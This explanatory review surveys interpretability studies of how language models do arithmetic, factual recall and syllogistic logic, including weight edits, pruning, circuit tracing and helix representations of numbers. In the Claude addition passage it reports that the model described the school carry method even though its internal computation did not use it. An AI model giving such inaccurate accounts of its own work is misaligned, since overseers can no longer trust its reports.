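The edit ranks these components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. They edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking doesn't need labels showing which texts the model has memorised, although the researchers used such labels to choose the layers.

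### What the edited model can still do

Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of historical quotations. The researchers then measured how much of its original performance the model retained on a range of benchmarks.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
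| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

Performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall, and hardly fell at all on logic. This counts against the expectation that calculation and logic go together as "reasoning". The difference between open-book and closed-book questions also appears within one benchmark, TriviaQA. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to recall the answer, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia page.

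In one math word problem, the edited model uses the right operations and multiplies correctly but gets the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models write the same steps, getting 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both finish with 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gives 260 and the edited one gives 220. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's solutions follow the original's so closely, but other scores fit this pattern. Accuracy on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. On the harder multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, it fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics and stayed at about 26% in computer science.

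The edit also harmed some kinds of factual recall much more than others. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78% from its original level, while accuracy on questions about a country's largest city changed by only a few points. The damage was generally greater for rarer kinds of fact, although the researchers estimated rarity from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. A study that tested recall only with capital cities might therefore find components that matter much less for obscure facts.

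Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall both rely on specialised directions rather than general-purpose mechanisms. As evidence, they measured how strongly the activations for each task interact with flat and curved components. Activations for arithmetic and closed-book questions resembled those for memorised text, while activations for logic and open-book questions resembled those for ordinary text. But a flat direction could belong to a precise method of calculation that few texts require, rather than contain a memorised answer, so the edit can't settle whether models calculate sums or look them up.

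### One edit and a graded result

The edit harms arithmetic but has little effect on logic, which is a single dissociation. Without a second edit that harms logic but has little effect on arithmetic, the difference in the table may partly reflect how easily performance on each kind of task is disrupted. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, but a slightly disturbed model may still choose the right option in a multiple-choice question.

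The percentages also don't account for guessing. Guessing almost never solves a word problem that asks for a number, but it would score 50% on a test of formal fallacies, where the model judges whether an argument is valid. Accuracy on that test fell from 54% to 52%, which counts as 96% of the original performance even though the model lost half of its advantage over chance.

A higher score may not mean better logic either. Merullo and colleagues illustrate improved reasoning with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both the original and edited models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original model then combines this with the final "False" using "or", and answers true. The edited model uses "and", so it gets the right answer despite the earlier mistake.

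Comparison with another edit makes general fragility a less likely explanation for the loss of arithmetic. The existing method BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0%, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text by a similar amount to the curvature edit. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to only 61.0% with BalancedSubnet, and to 44.7% with the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet is an imperfect control because it left 60% of the historical quotations intact, so it probably made a narrower change. It also doesn't complete a double dissociation, since it lowered accuracy on formal fallacies by 8.8 points but barely changed accuracy on Boolean expressions or on deductions about three objects.

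The location of the edit matters too. Stolfo et al. and Cheng et al. found that later MLPs produce the results of sums, while *A Implies B* found that attention heads carry the effect of the question in a logic puzzle. An edit that changes only MLPs in layers 23 to 25 might therefore leave logic intact simply because it misses the components used for logic.

Even if the edit affects arithmetic and recall for the same reason, the two may not share a mechanism, because both could depend on rarely used components without having any in common. The result is good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a category if it includes both arithmetic and logic, but much weaker evidence that arithmetic is a form of recall.

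### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Researchers often use simple factual questions as a comparison task because they seem to need only recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models that can answer directly or after writing out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. For every model on both sets, reasoning increased the chance that at least one answer was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

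With 100 attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing, especially if the answer is a year, but reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt. The gain also doesn't seem to come from questions that look simple but need several steps. In SimpleQA-Verified, one of the question sets, 903 questions require only one fact, and reasoning didn't clearly help more on the questions labelled as complex. There were too few complex questions to rule out a moderate difference.

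The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The repeated filler also did better than a single "Let me think.", which they tested to check whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode. The extra tokens themselves therefore seem to help, probably by giving the model more computation before it has to answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

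The content of real reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in a new prompt with reasoning switched off. The model answered more accurately with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one example, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but it could after the researchers gave it the first nine from its own reasoning. They call this effect factual priming. False facts reduced accuracy. Even for the same question, the model was less likely to answer correctly after reasoning that contained one.

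None of this shows that recalling a fact requires logic. "Reasoning" here means any text the model writes before its answer, and "Let me think." contains no premises to reason from. The filler result suggests that recall can require more computation than a direct answer allows. The small transformer trained on invented facts had a related problem, since it could state a fact when asked directly but couldn't retrieve it later in a two-hop question.

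This creates problems for several of the designs above. If a researcher compares a model with reasoning switched on and off, the difference includes better recall as well as any logic. When researchers filter by known facts, a test with reasoning off will reject some facts that the model knows but can't easily reach. A test with reasoning on will accept facts that the model may be unable to retrieve when it has to answer immediately, as in most patching studies.

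### Looking for parameters that only mathematics needs

If abilities are thoroughly mixed inside a model, it should be difficult to remove one and leave the others. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, claim to do this for mathematics. Their method, MathNeuro, gives each parameter a score for each example:

score = |weight| × size of the activations that the weight multiplies

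They add up each parameter's scores over 500 maths problems, usually from GSM8K, and separately over 500 examples from either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, the test of general knowledge. In every layer, they find the highest-scoring parameters for each set and keep those that are on the maths list but not the other.

The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected parameters to zero nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems, but reduced performance on reading and general knowledge only about as much as removing the same number of random parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected parameters made up 1.51% of the model when MMLU was the comparison task and 1.84% when it was RACE, and were spread fairly evenly through the layers. With at least 100 examples, the parameters selected from two separate samples were about 95% the same. Zeroing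 them also hurt performance on other maths benchmarks, so they aren't specific to GSM8K.

This is another single dissociation, but it is better controlled than the curvature edit because the random baseline largely rules out general fragility. But the method can't show how separate mathematics is, because it discards every parameter that both tasks need. When Christ and colleagues removed the top maths parameters without this exclusion, the models lost their other abilities too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full maths list contained 15% of the parameters in each layer, so most of them also ranked highly for reading or general knowledge.

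Removing the selected parameters also damages more than calculation. One question asks how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet if she has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The original Llama correctly answers $5. One pruned version writes that her grandparents gave her $2, then keeps repeating that she received $15. The other writes that twice $15 is $15. Neither works out what Betty still needs. The curvature edit caused an error in a sum but left the steps of the sheep problem intact, while pruning prevents the model from setting up the problem at all.

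Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected parameters by multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model. This raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers on their 200 test questions. Here, too, the model can reach a right answer through wrong working. In their printed example, two people share a profit in the ratio 2:5, and the larger share is $2,500. The strengthened model sets up the wrong equation, 2/7 = 2,500/x, and then solves it wrongly to get 3,500, which happens to be the correct total, so its final answer is right.

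In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three models in English, German, French and Hindi. They first removed mathematics, physics and other quantitative subjects from MMLU, since these could make maths parameters look like general ones and so keep them off the list. In the problems that a model solved only after they strengthened its maths parameters, most of the improvement came from corrected arithmetic, and the reasoning stayed largely the same. This doesn't contradict the pruning results, because removing parameters can break any step that a solution needs, while strengthening them helps mainly where the model was already making mistakes.

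Some of the parameters affect the form of the answer. When Shomali and colleagues removed about 16,000 of them from Qwen3 4B, its score on English GSM8K improved, mainly because the model wrote shorter solutions and followed the required format more often. The improvement nearly disappeared under a scoring method that accepted the right number in any format.

The selected parameters also differed between languages, with the most overlap in the middle layers. If they handled only calculation, we would expect them to be nearly the same in every language, because 24 + 12 is the same problem in English and Hindi. Part of the difference arises because the English list is longer, which lowers the measured overlap. But the lists probably also include parameters for reading a problem in a particular language.

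### Circuits for sums and for word problems

Circuit studies separate calculation from language more directly. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out in words were less similar, even though the expression was the same. Arithmetic circuits generally couldn't do linguistic tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and linguistic circuits generally couldn't do arithmetic. Because the study tested both directions, its result is closer to a double dissociation than the result of either weight edit.

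However, the separation is between arithmetic and language, not between arithmetic and logic. Word problems fell between calculating and converting expressions, but the models solved only 11% to 37% of them. The paired word problems differed only in their numbers, so the comparison would have missed components that choose the operation. Kisako and colleagues caution that circuits with little overlap may still depend on each other, because a few shared connections can matter a lot.

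*All for One* (2025) tests whether a circuit for plain sums is enough for a word problem. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit found on sums such as "A + B =" also reproduced the model's answers to "What is the sum of A and B?", with a faithfulness of 1.00. Its faithfulness fell to 0.005 on word problems that gave the number of cookies John and Jane each have and asked for the total, although the full model got 99.8% of these problems right. Reading the story requires something outside the circuit. Once the model has found the numbers, though, it might add them with the same circuit or in some other way. Disabling the circuit while the model solves the word problem would help distinguish these possibilities.

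## Whether models calculate sums or look them up

Comparing arithmetic with factual recall separates calculation from retrieval only if a model does sums and recalls facts in different ways. The curvature edit harmed both arithmetic and recall, and left open whether a model looks up 7 + 5 much as it recalls a capital city.

A model could look up whole sums in a table, which would need 10,000 entries to cover all pairs of numbers below 100. Or it could store only the 100 sums of single digits and combine them, as people do on paper. It could also calculate sums without a table, using a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. Both tables would contain the same entry for 7 + 5, so experiments need larger numbers, such as 36 + 59, to distinguish between the two.

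### Neurons that respond to patterns of numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They gave each model bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it solved. Late MLP layers had large effects at the last position, as in the earlier work on result-related layers. In Llama3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

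An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, but for each operation, about 200 per layer (3,200 across the 16 late layers) were enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder, or when the two numbers are the same.

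None of these neurons identifies the answer alone. The model answers 158 because many of them each boost that number slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern, counting a match when more than 60% of the sums overlapped.

To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. They also took individual sums and switched off neurons for the patterns each one fits. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training.

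These results are evidence against the models storing each sum separately, because a single pattern covers many sums. There are also too few neurons, at 3,200, to have one for each of the about 500,000 additions with a result below 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use many small memorised rules rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation.

Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong with these rules. On those sums, its neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost than on the sums it got right. A shortage of relevant neurons didn't cause the errors, since the sums it got wrong fitted more patterns on average. One weakness of the study is that the researchers defined the patterns after looking at the plots. A neuron can fit a category such as "results between 150 and 180" and still be part of something more systematic.

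### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose something more systematic. They studied additions of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found two kinds of structure in the vector for a number. One part rises steadily with the number. The rest repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so that, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position on the circle with period 10. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix. Their formula for the vector of a number a is

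vector ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. The list in brackets has nine entries, compared with the 4,096 numbers in GPT-J's actual vector.

On a circle, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, two of the circles would work like this:

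| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, without full turns | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle with period 100 already gives 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so it gives the last digit more reliably.

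The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching in the formula's version of a number's vector instead of the real one. They compared this version with another nine-number summary, made from the directions in which the vectors vary most (the principal components). The table shows each summary's largest effect as a share of the real vector's largest effect.

| Task | Helix | Principal components |
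|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction, but it is less complete for the other tasks. One of those tasks only requires the model to repeat a number, so the helix must leave out some useful information that the vector contains about the number.

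In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. The researchers found good evidence for what goes into the middle stage and what comes out, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

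cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

This step matters most for the question of lookup, because neurons in layers 14 to 18 could also produce the right point on the circle for the sum if they had memorised that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses together. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

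### Rough size and last digit

Both studies used fairly small models with public weights. Researchers have also examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLPs, then trace how the parts of this "replacement model" affect one another on a given prompt. These parts, called features, each respond to some recognisable property of the text.

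For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths that run in parallel:

1. On the rough path, features for "add something near 57" feed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of last digits. This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude does not carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the rough estimate rules out 85 and 105. The estimate only needs to be within 5 of the answer. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the usual school method, including the carried 1.

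The researchers describe the feature for 6 and 9 as part of a lookup table, and they conclude that the model has memorised the sums of single digits. On this account, 36 + 59 needs both lookup and calculation, because the model retrieves the last digit and then combines it with an estimate to get an answer that the table doesn't contain. In a related example, (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also supply the 9 to the multiplication. Features that respond to an unfinished expression make the second use more likely.

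### Addition where nobody has written a sum

The same feature for 6 and 9 also responds to text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts it will end at minute 45. Another is a table of costs that rise by about the same amount each month.

The strongest example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model has to predict the year. A volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature contributes to the answer rather than just happening to be active.

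"In what year did volume 36 of *Polymer* appear?" could easily be used as a factual question in a comparison task. If the model answers it by adding, components that do addition will respond to both the sums and the facts. A researcher who subtracts the responses to the facts from the responses to the sums will then remove some of the components they are looking for, and may conclude that those components aren't specific to arithmetic. Shomali and colleagues dropped quantitative subjects from their general-knowledge questions to avoid a problem like this, but questions about dates in history could still involve addition.

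The citation and the tables do contain numbers, but leaving out digits may not be enough. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) looks at how Llama handles cyclic concepts such as months, which repeat in a fixed order. The researchers trained probes, which are simple readouts of a model's activations, to find the repeating components of numbers in addition problems. By altering those components at layer 18 during the cyclic tasks, they steered Llama's answers towards values they had chosen. A question about which month comes half a year after August may therefore be a poor control for addition, even though it contains no digits.

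Researchers could screen comparison tasks by checking whether they activate the components already found for sums. Any question that strongly activates these components needs a closer look, even if its wording doesn't suggest arithmetic. Questions about capitals are probably less likely to involve arithmetic than questions about years, ages or durations.

### Whether the same parts serve other problems

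If models add by a general method, the parts involved should work in any problem that calls for addition. In *All for One*, a circuit for plain sums couldn't reproduce Llama-3-8B's answers to word problems. This left open whether the model adds in the same way once it has found the numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most when the same calculation appears as a plain sum, a word problem or Python code. They tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

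The overlap between the three forms was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each late layer and shrank as lower-ranked neurons were added. This suggests that the forms share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are more specific to each form. The test of whether the shared neurons are sufficient leaves every attention head and all the layers before layer 16 intact, so the result is compatible with *All for One*. The model may need different parts to read a story and then use the same late neurons to produce the number.

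The researchers also took cases where a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the success into the failure. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit. But both forms have the same answer, and the classifier can already decode it from these layers, so the patch may just be copying over the finished answer. The experiment shows that the forms share a way of expressing the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share a way of calculating it.

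In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined longer expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Addition and subtraction shared many attention heads, while multiplication and division each relied on a more distinct set. For example, one head in layer 32 carried numbers to the last position for addition and subtraction, but had no effect or a slightly harmful one when the expression contained only multiplication and division. If a study tests only addition, "arithmetic" may therefore be too broad a name for the components it finds.

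The same paper has evidence on whether a model looks up the value of a whole expression. For (a − b) + (c − d), the researchers copied the vector at the last position into an expression made of zeros and checked which number the model produced. The values of a − b and c − d appeared mostly around layer 32, and the final result around layer 36. They then took the 32 attention heads that matter most to a particular MLP layer and replaced their activations with those from an altered expression. The table shows how often each value could still be read.

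| Heads disrupted | a − b | c − d | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Those feeding MLP layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Those feeding MLP layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Disrupting the earlier stage spoils both the differences and the final result, while disrupting the later stage spoils only the result. One would expect this if the model works out the differences and then adds them, since a stored answer for the whole expression wouldn't depend on the differences. But the model may still look up each difference, and Li and colleagues found this dependence only for some kinds of expression.

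Comparing numbers is simpler than adding them, but the parts of the model involved still differ between models. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six got at least 98% right. In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads in layer 24 restored 37% and 20% of the difference between the answers, and no other head restored more than 8%. The other three Qwen models also relied on a few heads in a middle or late layer. In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the information was already visible several layers before the most influential head, so that head was probably passing on a result from elsewhere.

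The contrast between the families is less clear than the paper suggests. Bhardia and colleagues write that no head stands out in Llama, but its top head restored 23% and the next 9%. In Qwen2.5-7B the top two restored 22% and 13%, a smaller gap. The researchers looked for where the information appears by plotting only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so a weaker signal could exist earlier without showing up in the plot.

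The prompts also confound "greater than" with "yes". Swapping the two numbers always changes the right answer from "Yes" to "No", so a head that seems to represent the comparison might instead represent the answer. Asking whether 1923 is less than 1987 would separate the two.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement about addition is over how to describe the same activity. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found that around 1% of neurons do most of the addition. One paper describes a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 as a remainder rule, while the other describes it as reading the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following a circle with a longer period. In Claude, the exact path does the job of the short-period circle, and the rough path does the job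 of the longer-period one.

The papers conflict over whether models use one procedure for all sums. A model using the Clock algorithm applies the same operation to familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and its mistakes come from imprecise angles. If a model instead uses a collection of rules, it can get a sum wrong because the rules that apply to that sum are weak. Finding a helix doesn't show which method a model uses. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers and still use them differently. When the researchers trained models from scratch on addition, with each number as one token, several strategies worked, and the representation that emerged depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

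Larger models may also use more than one procedure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers in a sum get longer. The formula worked for DeepSeek and Google's Flash model but failed for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt made Gemini Pro add digit by digit in a fixed way, the formula worked for it too. The researchers suggest that Gemini Pro normally chooses different methods for different lengths. This evidence comes only from the models' answers, so it can't show what the methods are.

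The evidence best fits a mixture in which stored digit sums and other narrow rules feed a more general representation of size and last digits. A comparison between sums and factual questions can then still find a real division inside the model, because stored digit sums and facts about capitals act at different places in it. But the division would be between two kinds of stored content, with the sums side also including whatever combines the pieces of a sum. Labelling the two sides "calculation" and "retrieval" would therefore overstate what the comparison shows.

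### A test that would tell lookup from calculation

A better test would ablate the components that matter for some common sums and see what happens to rarer ones. Suppose a researcher finds the components that matter most for 36 + 59 and switches them off. The accounts make different predictions about other sums:

| How the model adds | 46 + 29 (same last digits) | 52 + 43 (same answer) | 41 + 22 (neither) |
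|---|---|---|---|
| Stores whole sums | Right | Right | Right |
| Stores digit sums | Wrong last digit | Right | Right |
| One procedure for every pair | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The sum 52 + 43 is a control because it has the same answer as 36 + 59 but shares no digit sums with it. If the model gets 52 + 43 wrong but still gets 41 + 22 right, the researcher has probably switched off components that express the answer 95, however the model found it. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would control for general damage, which could otherwise be mistaken for the loss of a single procedure.

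How often a sum appears in the training data matters because a model could store the common sums and calculate the rest. Researchers can count these appearances for a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. They would use common sums to choose which components to disable, then test the effect on rare sums of similar difficulty. If the model then fails on common sums but still answers rare ones correctly, it has at least two ways to add.

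The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues come closest to testing this. They reduced accuracy more on sums that fit a pattern than on sums that didn't, which would be unexpected if the model stored whole sums or used a single procedure for all of them. But the researchers grouped the sums by pattern rather than by frequency, so their results can't distinguish a rule that the model can apply to new pairs of numbers from one that covers only pairs it saw in training. Training a small model with certain pairs held out would distinguish the two, although a pretrained model might not add in the same way.

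## Whether logic found on abstract symbols carries over to familiar content

Logic puzzles written in letters help explain ordinary reasoning only if a model processes "all pilots are people" with the same components as "all A are B". Syllogisms are a good way to test this because a researcher can change the words while keeping the logical form.

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each about all, none or some of a group. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. The table shows one valid form in three versions, with examples from *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024).

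| Version | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B | All B are C | All A are C |
| Believable | All men are humans | All humans are mortal | All men are mortal |
| Unbelievable | All pilots are people | All people are blond | All pilots are blond |

The last conclusion is false, but it follows from its premises just as the other two do. In each version, the term that links the premises (B, "humans" or "people") is called the middle term.

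### Content effects

People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call a content effect. Evans, Barston and Pollard studied it in syllogisms in 1983. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) tested language models for the same bias and found that they reasoned more accurately when a problem agreed with what is true in the world. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that a model might wrongly accept: all students read, some readers are professors, so some students are professors. The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow, because the professors who read might not be students.

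Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) label problems by their content in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*. Their NeuBAROCO dataset has 790 syllogisms in English and Japanese, of which 98 are *symbolic* (written in letters), 404 are *congruent* with common sense and 238 are *incongruent* with it. The other 50 are unclear or need specialist knowledge. They also gave models, all from 2023 or earlier, 80 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The table shows some accuracies.

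| | Symbolic | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 45% | 72.5% | 25% |
| Llama-2-70B, English | 65% | 62.5% | 35% |
| GPT-4, English | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4, Japanese | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| People, Japanese | 49.1% | 51.2% | 59.7% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did much worse on incongruent problems, as a content effect would predict. But people did best on them, which suggests that the three groups of problems also differ in logical difficulty. A single odd premise is enough to make a problem incongruent, even if common sense wouldn't push a reader towards the wrong answer. GPT-4 did worst on problems with letters in both languages, so letters don't necessarily make a problem easier.

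### A circuit for one valid form

Kim and colleagues use the same logical form throughout. They give a model an unfinished syllogism, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the model succeeds if it scores C higher than B. They mainly study GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads, because it did far better than the smallest GPT-2.

They made two kinds of change to the prompt. The first replaces only the second B, giving "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". This breaks the link between the premises, so C no longer follows. The second replaces every letter, which helps locate the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt. The results suggest a circuit with three stages:

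1. **Recitation:** Heads in layers 9 to 12 copy the first B to the end of the prompt, so the model leans towards repeating "all A are B".
2. **Suppression:** Heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that B appears in both premises. A head in layer 11 reads the second B and writes information at the position of C that lowers B's score.
3. **Moving the answer:** Later heads, mostly in layers 14 to 18, carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, and C overtakes B.

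The evidence for suppression comes partly from the layer 11 head's weights. Kim and colleagues used them to calculate how the head would change every letter's score when it attends to a given letter. The clearest effect was to lower the score of the letter it attends to.

They then tested the circuit by replacing attention heads' outputs with their averages. Performance fell steadily as they removed the circuit's heads, and it recovered completely when they kept those heads and removed all the others. The circuit also passed both tests when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each A is B" instead of "all A are B". They left the MLP layers in place, so the result shows only that no other attention heads are needed.

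It is less clear that the circuit performs a deduction. "All A are B" is one of the premises, so a model that answers B has made no logical error. C is also the only letter that appears once in the prompt, so a model could get every problem right by suppressing repeated letters, much as it could find the recipient in the sentence about John and Mary by suppressing the repeated name. Replacing the second B removes both the repetition and the logical link, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

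An invalid argument would show whether the model applies logic or just picks the letter that appears once. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", C still appears only once, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Kim and colleagues tested other forms, but only valid ones. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 Medium got at least 60% right, none of which contains a negation. The model's accuracy over all 15 forms ranged from 4% to 84%, even though the letter that appears once is the right answer in every form, so it doesn't use that shortcut consistently, but it doesn't apply general rules of logic either. The researchers describe the circuit as error correction, unlike the way an expert would reason about a syllogism.

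### From letters to words

To test whether the circuit works on familiar content, the researchers wrote 90 believable and 90 unbelievable arguments of the same form. Every term is a single token, so the prompts have the same length as those with letters. Removing the circuit lowered performance on both sets, so the circuit is necessary for words too. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance on believable arguments. On unbelievable ones, performance improved as the researchers added the circuit's heads back, but did not return to its original level.

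They also tested whether the model's beliefs influence its answer by changing only the subject, which is "men" in the argument about mortality. The subject shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans", because the form is valid for any subject. They measured how far the gap between the two scores fell after the change:

| Arguments | Average fall | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.00 | ±0.64 |
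| Words | 0.66 | ±1.27 |

Kim and colleagues report that the gap for words fell by about 300% of its original size, so it started at only about 0.22. After the change, the model on average preferred the middle term.

If the spread is a standard deviation over 90 arguments, the standard error for words is about 0.13, so the average fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But individual arguments vary so much that, if the distribution is normal, changing the subject would help the model in about 30% of them.

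The contrast with letters is weaker evidence than it looks. Swapping one random letter for another should not push the scores in any particular direction, so the changes will tend to average out to zero even if the model is sensitive to each letter. Changing "men" in a believable argument breaks a true association between men and mortality, so it is more likely to push the scores one way. The spreads are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the subject also affects the answer when it is a letter, but about half as much.

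Other models show that success with letters doesn't guarantee success with words. A coin flip would get 50% on this task.

| Model | Letters | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen have the expected content effect. Pythia does no better than chance on either kind of words, and it does slightly worse on the believable ones, so belief can't be the main cause of its errors. The pattern of suppression is similar in Pythia and Llama, but in Qwen suppression happens at the last position.

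### Was the mechanism ever independent of content?

Kim and colleagues favour the reading that the model has a content-free mechanism for this form, and that other heads carrying world knowledge interfere with it. They call this interference contamination. In support, they note that the heads that move terms to the end of the prompt form a noisier pattern for words than for letters.

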